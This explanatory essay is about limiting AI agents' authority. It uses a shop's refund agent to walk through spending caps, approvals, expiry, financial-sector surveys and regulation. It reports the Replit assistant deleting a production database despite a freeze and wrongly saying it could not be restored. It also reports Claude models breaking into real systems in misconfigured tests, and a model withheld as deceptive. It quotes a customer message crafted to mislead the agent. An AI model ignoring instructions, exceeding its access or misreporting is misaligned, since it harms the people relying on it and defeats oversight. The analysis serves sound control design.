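Most of the shop's refund requests are routine. In a routine request, the customer returned an unopened item within 30 days, and the warehouse has scanned it. A fixed workflow, which is a program whose steps a person wrote in advance, can pay these refunds without an AI model. Suppose it settles 1,400 of the 2,000 requests that arrive each day. No short list of rules covers the other 600, which include cases like a photo of a broken lamp or a long complaint about a parcel that a neighbour may have taken.

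*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes that a team write down why it needs an agent before building one. Its form, the Agency Justification Record, lists six conditions, most of which a task should meet. The paper includes completed records for two imagined systems, one that prepares hospital patients for discharge and one that comments on programmers' code.

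| Condition | Hospital discharge | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fix the steps in advance | Yes | No |
| The material is free text or ambiguous | Yes | No |
| The task requires acting in several other systems | Yes | No |
| People can check progress before harm occurs | Yes | Yes |
| Limits can contain the harm | Yes | Yes |
| The team can name a worthwhile, measurable gain over a simpler method | Yes, delays at least 20% lower over 90 patient stays | No, little gain expected |

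The hospital gets its agent, and the programmers get a single model that drafts comments when asked. The shop's 600 awkward requests would probably pass and its 1,400 routine ones would fail.

The form also rules out an agent where a fixed workflow already handles the task, where nobody can verify the results, or where the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. The hospital example seems to break that last rule, since a mistaken discharge can injure a patient. Arora and colleagues avoid the problem by forbidding the agent to sign discharge orders, send instructions to patients or change standing medication orders. A team could get almost any task approved by adding such restrictions, so the list of forbidden actions deserves more scrutiny than the six answers.

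The last condition is the most useful because the team must commit to a number before it has an agent to defend. Arora and colleagues developed the form with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tried it on a real system.

### The limits on a refund agent

The shop gives its agent the 600 requests and sets these limits.

| Limit | Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent can read orders, delivery records and the refund policy | Changing an order to make it eligible |
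| One permitted action | It can request a refund to the card that paid | Sending money to somebody else |
| Spending caps | £50 per order, £12,000 per day | A large loss, or a fast run of small ones |
| Approval | Staff decide anything above £50 | An expensive mistake on one order |
| Delay | Money leaves the next morning | Losses that staff spot the same day |
| Expiry | Each permission covers one order for 15 minutes | Acting on an approval after the facts have changed |

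The payment system has to enforce these limits, because the agent reads text written by strangers. A customer can write "your manager has already approved £400", and the model may treat it as true. The payment system never reads the message, so it still blocks the payment for exceeding the limit. The £50 cap also has to apply to the total refunded on an order, or the agent could pay £90 in two parts.

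In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) note that a sequence of steps can be forbidden even if each step is permitted, as when the same person drafts a payment and approves it. They use the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions an agent may take without asking. In their example, an agent that rebooks business trips may hold a new fare without asking if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost is at most 200. Otherwise it must ask. The agent cannot buy tickets, so undoing its work only means releasing the hold.

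Armesto and Kolb also suggest demanding more certainty for more serious actions:

allow the action if the probability that it meets every rule ≥ *α*(severity)

Here *α* is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. They do not say how to set it, but it is easy to calculate for refunds. If a staff review costs £2 and always catches a mistake, paying a refund of *r* pounds without review makes sense when (1 − *p*) × *r* is less than £2, where *p* is the chance that the refund is correct. The agent would need to be more than 80% sure for a £10 refund, 96% for £50 and 99.6% for £500.

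*p* is hard to know. If the agent estimates *p* itself, an overconfident agent gets more authority than it should. A flat £50 cap doesn't depend on the agent's estimate.

Caps miss some faults. Suppose 500 of the 600 requests are for £50 or less, and on a normal day the agent grants 400 of those at an average of £20, paying out £8,000. If a fault made it grant all 500, it would pay out £10,000. That is still below the daily cap, so the shop would lose £2,000 a day without triggering an alarm. Lowering the cap to £9,000 would catch the fault but would also stop payments on the busy days after Christmas. Staff checking 20 random payments a day would be better. If a fifth of payments were unjustified, they would have a 99% chance of finding at least one unjustified payment each day.

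Expiry is the least familiar of the limits. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives every approval a version number that goes out of date when the agent's authority changes. In the example, an agent gets permission for a trade under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. The last checkpoint rejects the old order before it reaches the market, although nobody has cancelled it. In the shop, the same mechanism would block an approved refund if the customer's bank had since returned the money.

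### Authority that depends on the stakes

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a broader scheme in which the amount of oversight depends on the task, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result and how far they can undo it. Sending an email to a customer needs tighter control than drafting it, because sending can't be undone. Tasks with results that are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, can go to an agent that nobody has much reason to trust.

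For a serious task, monitoring an agent may cost so much that using a person is cheaper. If an agent prepares a contract for £1 but checking it takes £300 of a lawyer's time, a shop would spend less by paying a lawyer £250 to write it.

Arora and colleagues apply the idea by sorting an agent's actions into three tiers. The agent may take some actions alone, may only propose others, and may never take the rest, no matter who instructs it to. For the refund agent, reading an order belongs in the first tier, issuing a £90 refund in the second, and changing a customer's bank details in the third.

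Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control people hand over. The lowest level is a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next, and the highest is one that writes and runs its own code without constraints. They argue that the risks to people grow at every level and that nobody should build systems at the highest. They object to systems that operate beyond the constraints people set. Coding agents now write and run code every day, but most of that work takes place within some limits, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The refund agent would also be acceptable under this view because the shop decides in advance what it can pay.

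The evidence behind all these proposals is thin. Tomašev and colleagues offer a framework, Mitchell and colleagues make an argument, and Armesto and Kolb describe their work as a research agenda. Shajari tested software, though only with a simulated broker. Those tests show that the program refuses outdated orders as designed, but not how much harm it would prevent in a real firm.

### Limits that nobody enforced

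The best-documented case of an agent destroying live data is the Replit assistant's deletion of a production database in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with the assistant and posting about it publicly. He had declared a freeze and told the assistant in writing to change nothing without his permission. It then ran commands that deleted the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

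The freeze was only an instruction, and the assistant still had the access it needed to delete the data. A backup saved the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Either measure would have prevented the deletion even if the model still ignored instructions.

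In a second case, people believed a hard limit was in place when it wasn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that the tests were simulated, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models gave too little weight to signs that their targets were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

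A tester can check for this mistake before a run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. The shop should likewise test its refund agent by attempting a £51 refund before customers use it.

### How much authority institutions give agents

British financial firms use AI agents widely but give them little authority. In the Bank of England and FCA survey for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents and could report more than one kind of use. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports the results.

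| Use of agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting a person's decision | 80% |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Acting broadly, with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Of the 105 firms surveyed, no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for trades, payments or decisions about customers. A shop that lets an agent pay £50 refunds is therefore already giving it more authority than most City firms expect to. Although 94% of the firms had a company-wide AI policy, only about half reported continuous monitoring. All these figures are self-reported.

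The large trading firms JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater have people make the final decision on trades instead of letting AI decide by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng that summarises a Financial Times report.

Daly (2026) reports in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have also restricted or blocked third-party agents' access to accounts. The banks say they cannot easily tell whether a customer authorised what an agent is doing. The limit is crude because it also turns away customers whose agents have permission. Standards bodies are working on digital credentials that would show a bank who authorised an agent and for what, so the bank could accept some requests and refuse others.

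Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of detail. The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026, concluded that consumers must be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority", according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The review describes five roles for people (listed by the law firm TLT in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*). The last two are approver, who authorises what the AI has prepared, and observer, who monitors an AI acting within agreed limits. The shop's staff would be approvers for refunds above £50 and observers for the rest.

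In November the FCA published its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) describes these expectations in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks those systems create and which controls would work in real time and under stress. The firm and its senior managers stay responsible even when another company built the agent. Firms should also work out what a customer's agent is allowed to do and whether to accept payments from it.

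These duties let each firm choose its own caps, and many firms will struggle to meet the first requirement. Ifeng reports that only 24% of respondents to the October survey said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Arora and colleagues cite an index of 30 deployed agents, 25 of which had no published account of internal safety tests.

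Engineers of safety-critical products have stricter habits. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners, about a third of them in safety-critical or regulated fields. One, an architect of driver-assistance systems, aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. Engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years on one machine, to demonstrate that with 95% confidence by testing alone, so they have to rely on containing the AI instead. Another interviewee, whose customer wanted an underwater vehicle to run at the press of one button, described breaking the job into 250 parts that engineers could test.

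Bosch and colleagues suggest that an agent's authority should match the organisation's ability to check and contain it. Too much authority creates risk, and too little creates unnecessary friction. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, since their 18 interviews could not settle it.

### Approvals that become routine clicks

A person who approves hundreds of actions a day may stop reading them, much as the Citigroup trader clicked past a long list of warnings.

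Data on AI agents fit the same worry but don't prove it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks permission for every action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. By around 750 sessions the share was above 40%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

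One explanation is that users get tired of approving each action. Anthropic suggests instead that they learn to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, which would explain the extra interruptions. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so that the remaining users were the more trusting ones. The study covers a single product, and Anthropic did not measure whether the interruptions came in time.

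Blockchain News reports that Anthropic's researchers argue against requiring approval of every action because such rules would add friction without making anyone safer. The company sells the agent and benefits from fewer prompts, but the arithmetic can support its position. Suppose the refund agent is wrong on 2% of requests, making 10 small mistakes a day at £20 each and 2 large ones at £150 each. Staff who review only the 100 large requests catch 90% of the mistakes in them, so an average of £230 in mistakes gets through each day. If they review all 600, they hurry and catch 40%, so £300 gets through.

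| What staff review | Mistakes caught among those reviewed | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | £500 |
| Requests above £50 | 90% | £230 |
| Every request | 40% | £300 |

Reviewing everything takes six times as many reviews and leaves a larger loss. It would be better only if staff still caught more than 54% of mistakes. The catch rates are invented, and a real shop should measure its own by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue. Tomašev and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue. They do not give a number, and it surely differs between refunds and surgery.

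### Rivals who limit less

A shop that holds refunds overnight may lose customers to one that issues them immediately. If the rival's agent rarely fails, the careful shop will look slow for years before its caution proves useful, and it may go out of business first. Trading firms had the same problem in a falling market, where none wanted to be the first to stop selling.

So far, British finance shows little sign of a race to remove limits, since only about two of the 105 firms had given agents broad autonomy. But the survey covers only one point in time, and this could change quickly because firms may be waiting for somebody else to go first. Liability slows such a race because a firm that remains responsible for its agent has to pay for the agent's accidents, and so gains less by cutting controls. This works only to the extent that the firm can afford to pay for the damage and victims can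 trace it to the firm.

Developers of AI models face stronger pressure, but one still gave up a release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

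Withholding a model that strays outside its task also protects the customers with the weakest limits, who are most at risk from it. OpenAI could instead have released the model and told customers to restrict its permissions, but a developer cannot see whether each customer has a working spending cap or only a written instruction like Lemkin's.

The decision seems to have done OpenAI little harm. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Anthropic's best model on a combined index of benchmarks (Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). So a leading developer can skip a model and stay among the leaders, at least when it has another one nearly ready. A company with a single product, or one whose next model was a year away, would have found the choice much harder. Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's account of how bad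 the test results were.

### A weaker model with the same permissions

An overseer might choose a less capable model for extra safety and get more mistakes instead. Suppose the shop replaces its agent with a less capable one that is wrong on 4% of the small requests instead of 2%. The expected loss on those requests doubles from £200 to £400 a day. The worst possible day is no better, because the same £12,000 cap applies to both agents.

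Rabanser and colleagues found that the most capable models broke the fewest rules, which supports this objection in ordinary use. But more capable models are not always more consistent, and GPT-6.1 Astra is a reason not to assume that each new model will keep to its task better than the last.

The case for using a less capable model is stronger if the limits on its authority might fail. A model that could not break into a company's systems would have done no damage in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, however badly it judged the situation. An overseer who is unsure whether the limits work has some reason to prefer a model that can do less if it gets past them, but a much stronger reason to test them. Once tests show that the limits work, the overseer has good reason to use the more capable model within them.

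The shop can compare the two models by running both on the same thousand past requests without paying out real money. It should count the wrong refunds and every attempt at a forbidden action, including those the payment system blocked, because a model that keeps trying to pay £90 is safe only as long as the £50 cap works.
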